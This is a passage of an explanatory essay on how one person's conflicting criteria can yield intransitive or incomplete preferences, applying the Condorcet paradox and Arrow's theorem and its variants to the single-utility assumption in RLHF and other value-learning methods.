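# Intransitive and Conflicted Preferences within One Person, and the Learning of a Single Human Utility

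## Preferences, utility functions and what a value learner assumes

Value learning means inferring from a person's choices or judgments what an AI system should pursue on her behalf. The most widely used methods assume that each person has one utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and that her choices follow those numbers apart from some random error. But people often judge by several criteria at once, and these may conflict. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many rankings into one, developed around elections, but much of its mathematics also applies to a single person if her criteria are treated as the voters. It suggests that someone can rank options clearly by each criterion and still have no consistent overall ranking for a learning algorithm to find.

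### One reader and three drafts

Suppose a reader asks an AI system for feedback on an essay and receives three draft answers, A, B and C. She ranks them from best to worst on three criteria. Her ranking is A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for kindness; and C, A, B for brevity. Social choice theorists call such a list of rankings a profile.

Suppose she prefers whichever draft does better on at least two of the criteria. Then she prefers A to B, because A is more accurate and shorter; B to C, because B is more accurate and kinder; and C to A, because C is kinder and shorter. Her preferences form a cycle, so whichever draft the system gives her, she would prefer one of the others.

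The pattern is known as the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it for majority voting. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the same profile to model one individual with three criteria. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, presents choosing by a majority of criteria as one of two procedures that lead a person into systematic inconsistency; the other is treating options as equal when they are too similar to tell apart. Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the difficulty from majority rule to a wide class of rules for combining rankings.

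People probably judge AI answers by several criteria. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), annotators who pick the better of two responses implicitly weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, and compress them into one verdict. Several criteria can produce a cycle only if they disagree in a particular way. If the reader had ranked the drafts B, A, C for kindness, two of the three criteria would have favoured A over each of its rivals, and there would have been no cycle.

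Real choices also vary from one occasion to the next, so it helps to add probabilities to the example. Suppose the reader judges each comparison by a single criterion, which is accuracy with probability 0.45, kindness with probability 0.35 and brevity with probability 0.20. The bottom row shows the total probability of the criteria that favour each draft.

| Criterion | Ranking | Chance she goes by it | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
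|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C | 0.45 | A | B | A |
| Kindness | B, C, A | 0.35 | B | B | C |
| Brevity | C, A, B | 0.20 | A | C | C |
| All comparisons | | | A, 65% | B, 80% | C, 55% |

Here the cycle appears in the frequencies of her choices. She follows a transitive ranking each time she chooses, but the ranking changes between choices, and over many comparisons she mostly picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

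### When a utility function exists

Economists usually describe a person by her preferences alone, without asking where they came from. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a questionnaire that covers every pair of options and allows three answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. The answers define a relation, "at least as good as": x is at least as good as y if the person prefers x or regards the two as equally desirable. The relation is complete if it ranks every pair in at least one direction. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. In the textbook sense, a preference relation must have both properties, so the reader's cycle does not qualify.

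A utility function represents a preference relation if it gives x a number at least as high as y's exactly when x is at least as good as y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

One direction of the proof is short. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. Any preference relation that matches an ordering of numbers is therefore complete and transitive.

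For the other direction, Osborne and Rubinstein build the function from the bottom up. They first show that a complete and transitive relation on a finite set always has a worst option, possibly tied with others. This is obvious for one option. For more, they set one option, y, aside and find a worst option, x, among the rest. If y is at least as good as x, then x is worst overall. If y is worse than x, then by transitivity y is worse than all the others, and so worst overall. They then give the worst option or options utility 1, remove them, give the worst of the remainder utility 2, and continue until no options are left. Every option gets a number, with better options getting higher numbers because they are removed later, and equally good options getting the same number because they are removed together.

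The construction fails at the first step for the reader's cycle. A is worse than C, C is worse than B and B is worse than A, so no draft is worst. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The theorem's restriction to finite sets matters because, as Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, completeness and transitivity may not be enough on infinite sets. The restriction matters little here, since the cycle involves only three drafts.

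Utility in this sense is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* gives the example of someone who chooses Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over Lays. Her utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 10 and −100. Expected utility theory extends this to lotteries over the options. If a person's preferences cover these lotteries and satisfy some further conditions, she ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility, and the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities become meaningful.

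### How a value learner uses comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on comparisons. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, an algorithm fits a scoring function to their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice.

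The assumption of a single utility enters with the choice model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, start from preferences that they assume to be complete and transitive, and represent them by a reward function, their term for utility. Taken literally, this implies that a person asked the same question twice always gives the same answer. People do not, so the model adds a random term to each option's utility, drawn afresh at every comparison, and the person picks the option with the larger sum. If the random terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probabilities take a simple form:

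P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities, through the S-shaped logistic function. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is trained to give each option a single score that stands in for human utility. In RLHF it is often a language model with an extra component that outputs one number. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, which calculates the probability of each choice by applying the logistic function to the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. To do this, the algorithm seeks to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this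 as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding the same constant to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

In the last stage, the algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before this stage. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

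Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons. It looks for a function under which the person's actions are the best, or at least likely. It too assumes that a single function explains everything the person did.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls relying on a single reward a strong assumption that restricts which patterns of preference the model can express. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that preference modelling at best compresses many dimensions into one scalar. This compression is not necessarily harmful. If the reader scored each draft for accuracy, kindness and brevity and always added the scores with the same weights, her total would be a valid utility function. The single-reward assumption fails when her way of combining the criteria produces no consistent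 total.

The three drafts show how tight the restriction is. The reader chooses A over B 65% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's utility 0.62 above B's. She chooses B over C 80% of the time, which puts B's utility 1.39 above C's. These gaps add, so A's utility must be 2.01 above C's, and she should choose A over C 88% of the time. She actually does so 45% of the time. No three utilities reproduce all three percentages, so a fitted model can only return a compromise among them.

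### Noise, cycles and unresolved conflict

A person's answers can depart from a single utility function in at least three ways, and the remedies differ.

A person may have a stable ranking but sometimes fail to act on it, for reasons such as haste or inattention. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how much there can be. Ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first found one answer much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals in close calls, although with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance.

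A reversal does not have to be an error, either. If the reader with the three drafts compares B and C twice, choosing a criterion anew each time, she gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. How often people repeat their choice between two options therefore cannot show whether they are making mistakes about one ranking or switching between several.

Telling noise from a cycle takes at least three options and many repetitions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the option with the higher utility more than half the time, however noisy she is, so her majority choices cannot form a cycle. A single pass through the three pairs is much less informative, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of passes, and the reader, choosing independently each time, would produce one in about 32%. With more data,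 noise averages out and the ranking emerges, but if the cycle is genuine, more data only gives more precise estimates of percentages that no utility function fits.

Raheja and Pochhi trace cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example of this from the philosopher George Schumm that resembles the three drafts but works differently. Someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. Their judgements are inconsistent even within a single colour. The red balls of boxes 1 and 2 both seem as attractive as the red ball of box 3, yet box 1's red ball is more attractive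 than box 2's. The reader's judgements on each criterion are consistent, so asking her to look more closely at the accuracy of each draft would not remove her cycle.

The remaining possibility is that she has not settled the conflict. Suppose she prefers one draft to another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. This rule never produces a cycle, but it leaves all three pairs unranked, because in every pair each draft is better than the other on some criterion. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that she neither prefers one of two drafts nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent between A and B, a correction that made A slightly better in every respect would make her prefer A, but if she cannot rank them, she may still be unable to after the correction.

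The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. The first is a gap that reflection or further information would close in exactly one way, the second is one she could close in several ways, and the third is one she cannot close, such as a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A value learner has a hidden complete ranking to discover only when the gaps are of the first kind. Some gaps also don't matter, since someone who knows which of five options she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

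Comparison data usually hide incomplete preferences. Rubinstein notes that the economist's questionnaire rules out answers such as "they are incomparable" and "it depends on the circumstances", and AI annotation forms tend to do the same. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", but they could not answer that they were unable to compare the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this omission makes current alignment procedures flawed from the start. A fully rational person who is forced to choose between options she cannot rank may weigh them differently on different occasions, and her answers then look like the errors of someone with limited reasoning ability.

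The same goes for the reader's 65%, 80% and 55%. They might reflect a cycle of preferences that she would endorse, or she might have no overall view and, when pressed, choose by whichever criterion is on her mind. An interviewer could begin to tell which is true by letting her decline to choose.

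## Arrow's theorem applied to the criteria of one person

The reader with three drafts got a cycle because her rule was to prefer whichever draft did better on most of the criteria. Other rules would avoid the cycle, such as letting accuracy alone decide or awarding points for first and second place. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn the rankings of several voters into one overall ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem hard to reject. His proof uses only the list of rankings, so it applies whether they come from several voters or from the several criteria of one person.

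### The conditions inside one person

A rule in Arrow's sense takes a profile and returns an overall verdict on every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the conditions for voters, and Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, restates them for the criteria by which scientists choose between theories. For the reader and her drafts they are:

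- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for every possible profile, however the criteria rank the drafts.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one draft above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence: the overall ranking of two drafts depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose preferences always carry over to the overall ranking, whatever the other criteria favour.

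Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet these four conditions and always return a complete and transitive ranking when there are three or more options and finitely many criteria. A utility function requires such a ranking, so a rule that meets the four conditions cannot guarantee a utility function.

Under Unrestricted Domain, the reader's rule for combining criteria must give an overall ranking for every profile, meaning every possible combination of the criteria's rankings. Three drafts can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three criteria can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

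Under Independence, her preference between A and C cannot depend on where B ranks. The rule also uses only rankings, so it cannot take into account how much more accurate A is than C. If she added up weighted scores instead, the theorem would not apply to her. One dispute about applying the theorem to one person is whether people have such scores.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call a person devoted to one influence above all others a fanatic. Non-Dictatorship rules out such a person. Morreau argues that even a scientist who cares only about the truth should not let fit to the data always override the other criteria. Data contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters will fit the errors too and so predict new data badly.

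*Conflict and Social Agency* (1982) points out that an agent with a complete and transitive ranking must have resolved every conflict among her values before she chooses. It expresses doubt that rationality requires this of a person any more than of a society.

### Why one criterion ends up dictating

In the proof, a group of criteria is called decisive for A over B if the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every criterion in the group does, however the remaining criteria rank the two. Weak Pareto makes the group of all the criteria decisive for every pair. The proof starts with that group and narrows it to a single criterion that is decisive for every pair, which is called a dictator.

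The proof first shows that if a group of criteria prevails over all the others once, it always does. Suppose that in one profile every criterion in the group ranks A above B, every other criterion ranks B above A, and the overall ranking puts A above B. By Independence, the overall ranking must then put A above B in every profile where the criteria divide the same way over A and B.

The group is then decisive for A over C as well. Take any profile in which the whole group ranks A above C, and move only B, placing it between A and C in the group's rankings and at the top of all the others. Unrestricted Domain ensures that the rule gives a result for this new profile. The group now ranks A above B and all the other criteria rank B above A, so A comes above B overall. Every criterion ranks B above C, so by Weak Pareto B comes above C overall. By transitivity, A comes above C. No criterion has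 changed its ranking of A and C, so by Independence A was above C in the original profile too.

A similar move makes the group decisive for C over B. This time A goes between C and B in the group's rankings and at the bottom of all the others. Every criterion then ranks C above A, and the group again prevails for A over B, so C comes above B. These two moves replace either member of a pair with a third option, so repeating them leads from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, and every other pair. A group that is decisive over one pair is therefore decisive over all of them.

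Next, a decisive group of two or more criteria can always be made smaller. Split it into two parts, G and H, and consider this profile:

| Criteria | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Those in G | A, B, C |
| Those in H | B, C, A |
| Any outside the group | C, A, B |

This is the reader's own profile, with groups of criteria in place of accuracy, kindness and brevity. G and H both rank B above C, and together they are decisive, so B comes above C overall. If A also comes above C overall, then G prevails against all the other criteria, which all rank C above A. If A does not come above C, then C is at least as good as A, and since B is above C, B comes above A. H then prevails against all the other criteria, which all rank A above B. Either way, one of the two smaller groups prevails on a pair against every other criterion, so it is decisive over all pairs.

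Repeating the split leaves a smaller decisive group each time. Since the number of criteria is finite, the process ends with a single decisive criterion, which is a dictator. The argument requires at least three options. With only two, majority rule among the criteria meets all of Arrow's conditions.

### What familiar rules give up

Any rule the reader adopts must therefore break at least one of the conditions. Deciding by a majority of criteria meets all four conditions listed above, but it does not always produce a ranking, as her cycle shows.

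Borda counting always returns a ranking. It gives a draft one point for each rival it beats on each criterion. In the reader's profile every draft gets three points, so all three tie. (A draft's Borda score is its points divided by six, the number of comparisons it takes part in. This is its average chance of being chosen over the other drafts if she picks one of the three criteria at random for each comparison.) Suppose she checks the facts again and finds that C is more accurate than B, so her accuracy ranking becomes A, C, B. The totals become three points for A, two for B and four for C. This violates Independence, because A now ranks above B although every criterion ranks A and B exactly as before.

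Some engineers accept that drawback. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, reports that Dym and colleagues recommended a "pairwise comparison chart" for choosing between designs and showed that it is equivalent to the Borda count. They defended the chart on practical grounds, arguing that it often leads to good designs.

Lexical priority ranks the criteria by importance and uses each one only to break ties left by those before it. If accuracy comes first, the reader ranks the drafts A, B, C. She then has a utility function, but accuracy is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though kindness and brevity still matter when two drafts are equally accurate.

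The table adds three rules that show the cost of dropping the remaining requirements.

| Rule | Result for the three drafts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of criteria | A over B, B over C, C over A | Transitivity |
| Borda counting | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Lexical priority, accuracy first | A, B, C | Non-Dictatorship |
| Prefer a draft only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one | No pair ranked | Completeness |
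| Alphabetical order, whatever the criteria favour | A, B, C | Weak Pareto |
| Majority of criteria, but only for profiles where it yields a ranking | No result | Unrestricted Domain |

### Settling for less than a full ranking

One could keep the four conditions and weaken the requirements on the overall preference. The mildest change is to require strict preference to be transitive but not indifference. Preferences that meet this weaker requirement are called quasi-transitive. People's indifference can already be intransitive when they treat options as equal because they are too similar to tell apart, since many small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

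This concession makes room for new rules, as Amartya Sen showed in 1969, but Allan Gibbard proved in the same year that they are all oligarchies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that some group determines the overall preference whenever its members agree, and each member can block any strict preference that goes against their own. If accuracy and kindness form the oligarchy, the reader prefers B to C, because both criteria favour B. The two criteria conflict on the other pairs, so she is indifferent between A and B and between A and C. Adding brevity would leave her indifferent between all three drafts. If the oligarchy is small, most criteria have no effect whenever its members agree, but a large one leaves most comparisons unsettled when criteria conflict.

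Even this escape requires allowing indifference to be quite irregular. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, proved that there must again be a dictator if the overall preference has to be a semiorder, the pattern produced by a person who notices only differences above a fixed threshold. We can see why an oligarchy of two fails this requirement by adding a fourth draft, D. Suppose accuracy ranks the drafts A, B, C, D and kindness ranks them C, D, A, B. The two criteria agree only that A is better than B and C is better than D, so every other pair comes out equal. If a threshold explained this pattern, the gaps in value between A and B and between C and D would each exceed it, while the gaps between A and D and between C and B would not. But the first two gaps add up to the same total as the other two, so no assignment of values can produce the pattern.

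Giving up completeness instead has a similar result. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark showed that if the overall preference must be transitive but may leave pairs unranked, there is again an oligarchy, a group that prevails when its members agree. When two members disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked. Weymark used this theorem to characterise the rule in the fourth row of the table, under which every criterion belongs to the oligarchy. For one person, Gibbard's and Weymark's versions differ in what conflict means. When the oligarchy disagrees about two drafts, the reader is indifferent between them under Gibbard's version, but her preferences are incomplete under Weymark's.

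Acyclicity is a still weaker demand, which forbids only cycles of strict preference. It guarantees that any finite set has at least one unbeaten option, which is enough for making a choice. Some acyclic rules give no criterion a veto. Suppose the reader adds a fourth criterion, tone, and prefers one draft to another only if at least three of the four criteria favour it. Her preferences among three drafts cannot form a cycle. A cycle would contain three preferences, each supported by at least three criteria, so it would need at least nine supports in all. But each criterion ranks the drafts transitively and so can support at most two of the three preferences, which means four criteria can supply at most eight.

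The protection disappears with a fourth draft. If four criteria rank the drafts ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, three of them favour A over B, three favour B over C, three favour C over D and three favour D over A. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved that when there are more options than individuals, any acyclic rule that meets Unrestricted Domain, Independence and Weak Pareto gives some individual a veto over at least a critical number of pairs of options. That number depends on how many options and individuals there are. If the individuals are one person's criteria, then under any such rule a person with three criteria needs only four options before one criterion must have a veto over some pairs. People choosing what to say or write usually have far more options than criteria.

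### Criteria that rank only some pairs

Arrow assumed that each voter ranks every pair of options, possibly with ties, but criteria often leave some pairs unranked. Morreau gives the example of Copernican astronomy, which is simpler than Ptolemaic astronomy in that its models need fewer circles. Copernican astronomy cannot be compared in this way with the phlogiston theory of combustion, which does not involve circles.

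Binder (2014) proves in *Plural identities and preference formation* that conflict among the parts of a person's identity, such as her values or objectives, can get worse when those parts rank only some pairs of options.

The first theorem replaces Weak Pareto and Independence with two other conditions. The first is that, for every pair of options, some criterion determines the overall preference when no other criterion ranks that pair. The second, Monotonicity, is that an overall preference for A over B persists if every criterion that favoured A still does and no criterion that had left the pair unranked now favours B. If there are at least two criteria and three options, and the overall preference must be transitive for every profile, then one criterion is a dictator, and the overall preference always matches that criterion's. Where the dictator does not rank a pair, neither does the person,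 even if all her other criteria agree. This is a stronger form of dictatorship than Arrow's, which lets the other criteria decide where the dictator is indifferent.

Binder's second theorem gives the criteria more equal power by requiring that each one decide any pair that it alone ranks. With at least two criteria and four options, every such rule that works for all profiles produces a cycle for at least one of them. The proof is a single example. Suppose accuracy ranks A above B and C above D but no other pairs, while kindness ranks B above C and D above A but no others, so the two criteria never disagree about a pair. Only one criterion ranks each of these four pairs, so the person must prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is a cycle.

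How worrying this result is depends on why a criterion leaves a pair unranked. If kindness has no bearing on a comparison, it seems reasonable to let accuracy settle it. But Binder mentions Joseph Raz's observation that many parents think that ranking their children against sums of money is incompatible with being a parent. Such a parent would not accept that financial gain should settle the matter just because parental love provides no ranking. The condition behind the second theorem is much less plausible for gaps of this kind.

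The third theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by allowing only profiles that meet a condition: if some criterion ranks A above B and some criterion ranks B above C, then some criterion ranks A above C. Under this restriction, the following rule is always transitive: prefer one option to another if at least one criterion favours it and none opposes it.

To see why, suppose the rule puts A above B and B above C. Some criterion must then favour A over C. If another criterion favoured C over A, the restriction, applied to this and the preference for A over B, would require some criterion to favour C over B. But then the rule would not have put B above C.

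The restriction excludes the four-draft example, in which no criterion ranks A above C. It allows the reader's original profile, because each draft there beats each of the others on some criterion. But for the same reason, the rule leaves all three pairs unranked, so it doesn't help her choose.

### What follows about an actual person

Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible profile. Any rule that meets the four conditions fails for at least one profile to return a complete and transitive ranking, but the theorem doesn't imply that a given person has such a profile. A small change to the reader's kindness ranking can remove her cycle, though the theorem still applies to her rule.

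The troublesome profiles may also be uncommon. Without ties, there are six ways to rank three drafts, so three criteria have 216 possible profiles. A majority of criteria produces a cycle in only 12 of them, or 5.6%. An impossibility over all profiles can therefore hold even when most profiles produce no cycle. The 5.6% does not estimate how often people have cycles, because real criteria are not rankings drawn at random, and more options create more opportunities for a cycle.

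A rule can fail to return a ranking without producing a cycle. The oligarchy of accuracy and kindness fails only because indifference is intransitive, and other rules fail because they leave some pairs of options unranked. A person may also use a rule such as Borda counting or lexical priority, which violates a different one of Arrow's conditions and never produces a cycle. Showing that someone has cyclic preferences therefore requires evidence about her criteria, how she combines them, or what she chooses.

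Suppose a person's criteria give her only rankings of the options, she prefers one option to another whenever all her criteria do, and her overall ranking would be complete and transitive however the criteria ranked the options. Arrow's theorem then implies that either one criterion always overrides the others, or her preference between two options sometimes depends on how her criteria rank a third. Anyone who assumes that people with several criteria always have a utility function must accept one of these consequences or give up one of the suppositions.

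### From voters to criteria

This reading of the theorem is almost as old as the theorem itself. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used Arrow's framework to explain why experiments had found cycles in individual preferences. On May's account, people prefer the option that is better on more criteria, so intransitivity is to be expected when the criteria conflict. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's existing preferences even approximately. This conclusion is much stronger than the theorem alone supports, and it also relies on the experiments.

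The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) that Arrow's theorem does not apply to a person weighing moral values, partly because a value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way.

Other writers were more receptive. In a 1986 chapter on Goethe's *Faust*, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to the individual decision-maker, treating the self as a collection of aspects, each with its own preferences. In the same year, Arrow himself and Hervé Raynaud used the framework to study industrial decisions with several criteria.

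Engineers later argued about whether Arrow's theorem applies to their work. Scott and Antonsson maintained that it does not, because engineering criteria usually have a simple form, such as "less is better" or "more is better". Gaertner replied with an example of four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power. From best to worst, they rank a, b, c, d by weight; c, b, d, a by power relative to weight; and d, a, b, c by cost. Each ranking is sensible. Yet a beats b on two of the three criteria, b beats d on two, and d beats a on two, so a single engineer deciding by a majority of criteria would face the same cycle as the reader.

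Leibo and colleagues bring the theorem into AI research. They model a person as something like a language model, whose behaviour depends on many influences absorbed from other people and from experience. They apply the theorem to how these social influences combine into an individual, whereas Arrow applied it to how individuals combine into a society. They find the theorem much less shocking in this setting, since everyone knows that people do not always act rationally, and they treat it mainly as a constraint on how a person's influences can combine.

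Leibo and colleagues give the example of a person whose preferences among holidays form a cycle. A health-conscious side of them prefers the beach to the mountains, an adventurous side prefers the mountains to a city trip, and an intellectual side prefers the city trip to the beach. The cycle arises because the options on offer determine which part of the person's identity governs each comparison, not because criteria are counted. Following Steedman and Krause, Leibo and colleagues suggest that when the context favours none of these identities, the person may waver until time pressure forces a choice.

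They also conclude that, without a context, no consistent utility function can combine all of a person's influences. Arrow's theorem alone does not establish this, and they further assume that influences provide only rankings, with no common scale for weighing one against another.

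## Whether the theorem's conditions hold inside one person

Arrow chose his conditions with voters in mind. Voters can change their preferences, and it is hard to compare how strongly two voters feel. A person's criteria, such as accuracy, kindness and brevity, may differ from voters in both respects, so a critic can accept Arrow's proof and still deny that the theorem applies to those criteria.

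### Whether the criteria could rank the options differently

Unrestricted Domain requires a result for every way the criteria could rank the drafts. But A, B and C are particular texts with fixed lengths, so brevity can rank them in only one way, which leaves at most 13² = 169 of the 2,197 profiles. If the facts the drafts report and what counts as kind are also fixed, only one profile remains.

Morreau makes this argument about scientific theories with a model called Toy Science, in which two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data, each rank seven theories. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories, so Unrestricted Domain would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion profiles. In Morreau's example at most 511 can occur, one for each possible set of data. New data can change which theory fits better, but not which is simpler. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific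 Rationality*, reconstructs the reasoning as being that simplicity is an essential property of a theory, while fit to the data is not.

Hurley's claim that a value can rank a given set of options in only one way rests on supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they differ descriptively. Anyone who imagines equality ranking two fully described societies in the opposite order is imagining different societies or a different value.

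Hedden and Nebel (2024) give several replies in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. Even if a ranking could not have been different, people may not know what it is. The reader needs some way of weighing her criteria before she has seen the drafts, and Arrow defended Unrestricted Domain on similar grounds. Options are also often less specific than complete texts or complete societies. For example, a public policy could have had different effects and still been the same policy.

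Fixing one criterion's ranking doesn't help much either. Hedden and Nebel cite a 2019 theorem by Nguyen for the case where one criterion has a fixed ranking and the others can rank the options in any way. If the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, then for any three options, either the fixed criterion determines the overall ranking of at least one pair, or some other criterion determines the overall ranking of all three.

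The best-known restriction that excludes the troublesome profiles is single-peakedness. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that, under each criterion, options rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked one on either side. With three drafts, this means that one of them is never ranked last. The reader's profile is not single-peaked, because C is last for accuracy, A for kindness and B for brevity. If her kindness ranking were B, A, C instead, A would never be last, and the profile would be single-peaked along the line B, A, C.

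Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a majority of criteria always produces a ranking if the profile is single-peaked and the number of criteria is odd. With three drafts, suppose A is never last and most criteria prefer C to A. Those criteria must rank the drafts C, A, B, so most criteria also prefer C to B. That rules out the reader's cycle, which requires a majority for B over C. The same argument with B and C swapped rules out a cycle in the other direction.

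### How often real criteria produce cycles

Measurements of AI systems give some idea of how often fixed criteria conflict in a way that produces a majority cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used published results for 23 language models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, and treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output as the criteria. In formal logic, the rankings of three models matched the reader's profile exactly. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5.

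Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure makes cycles look more common than they are, because a subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, which allows up to about 30,000 combinations per subject. In a separate test on selected and random sets of models, a majority of metrics gave a transitive ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

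The majority ranking was transitive more often when the metrics measured similar things. It was transitive in every profile with three measures of accuracy, but in 80.84% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. It was also transitive more often when there were fewer options. With three metrics, 98.3% of profiles were transitive for sets of three models, compared with 80.0% for sets of nine.

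These metrics are not one person's criteria, and no one was asked which model they preferred. But the study shows that ordinary measurements of fixed options can produce cyclic profiles. Someone who rejects Unrestricted Domain because most profiles never occur therefore cannot assume that cyclic profiles never occur.

### Different options in place of different rankings

One can also do without Unrestricted Domain. Even if the criteria can rank a given three drafts in only one way, the reader may face thousands of drafts, and the criteria will agree and conflict in other ways over other sets of three. Morreau calls a collection of profiles rich if, for every way the criteria could rank three options, some profile contains three options ranked that way.

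A variant of Arrow's theorem replaces Unrestricted Domain with richness, but it must also replace Independence with a stronger condition, neutrality. Independence concerns one pair of drafts at a time, whereas neutrality requires that if the criteria rank X and Y exactly as they rank two other drafts, V and W, then the overall preference between X and Y must match that between V and W. Morreau proves that, with finitely many criteria and a rich collection of profiles, no rule that always returns a complete and transitive ranking satisfies neutrality, Weak Pareto and Non-Dictatorship together.

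The proof finds the dictator by adding criteria one at a time. The reader compares a draft S with a draft T in four cases: S is worse on every criterion, better only on accuracy, better on accuracy and kindness, and better on all three. Richness ensures that drafts exist for each case. By Weak Pareto, she prefers T in the first case and S in the last, so at some point she stops preferring T. If she stops when S becomes better on kindness as well as accuracy, then kindness is a dictator.

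To see why, let X and Y be any two drafts where X is kinder than Y. By richness, there are drafts X′, Y′ and Z such that every criterion ranks X′ and Y′ the same way it ranks X and Y, and Z ranks highest of the three on accuracy, between X′ and Y′ on kindness, and lowest on brevity. Z beats Y′ on accuracy and kindness but not brevity, so Z is at least as good as Y′ overall. Z beats X′ on accuracy alone, so X′ is better than Z. By transitivity, X′ is better than Y′, and by neutrality, X is better than Y.

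In Toy Science, 12 theories and 52 sets of data are enough for a rich collection, even though the ranking by simplicity never changes. A single profile can also be enough if its options are varied enough. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved theorems of this kind in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were responding to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson's view that a society needs to rank its options only for the preferences its members actually have.

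The single-profile version suits one person particularly well because she has one set of criteria, and each gives one ranking of everything anyone might write for her. Whether that profile is rich depends on how independent the criteria are. For example, if extra accuracy always took extra words, no draft could beat another on both accuracy and brevity, and many patterns of rankings would be missing from the profile.

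### Whether the same conflict always has the same answer

Neutrality is easier to reject than Independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a transfer of money from Peter to Paul, which pleases Paul and displeases Peter whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the reverse. Under Neutrality, only the pattern of preferences counts, so the verdict must be the same in both cases.

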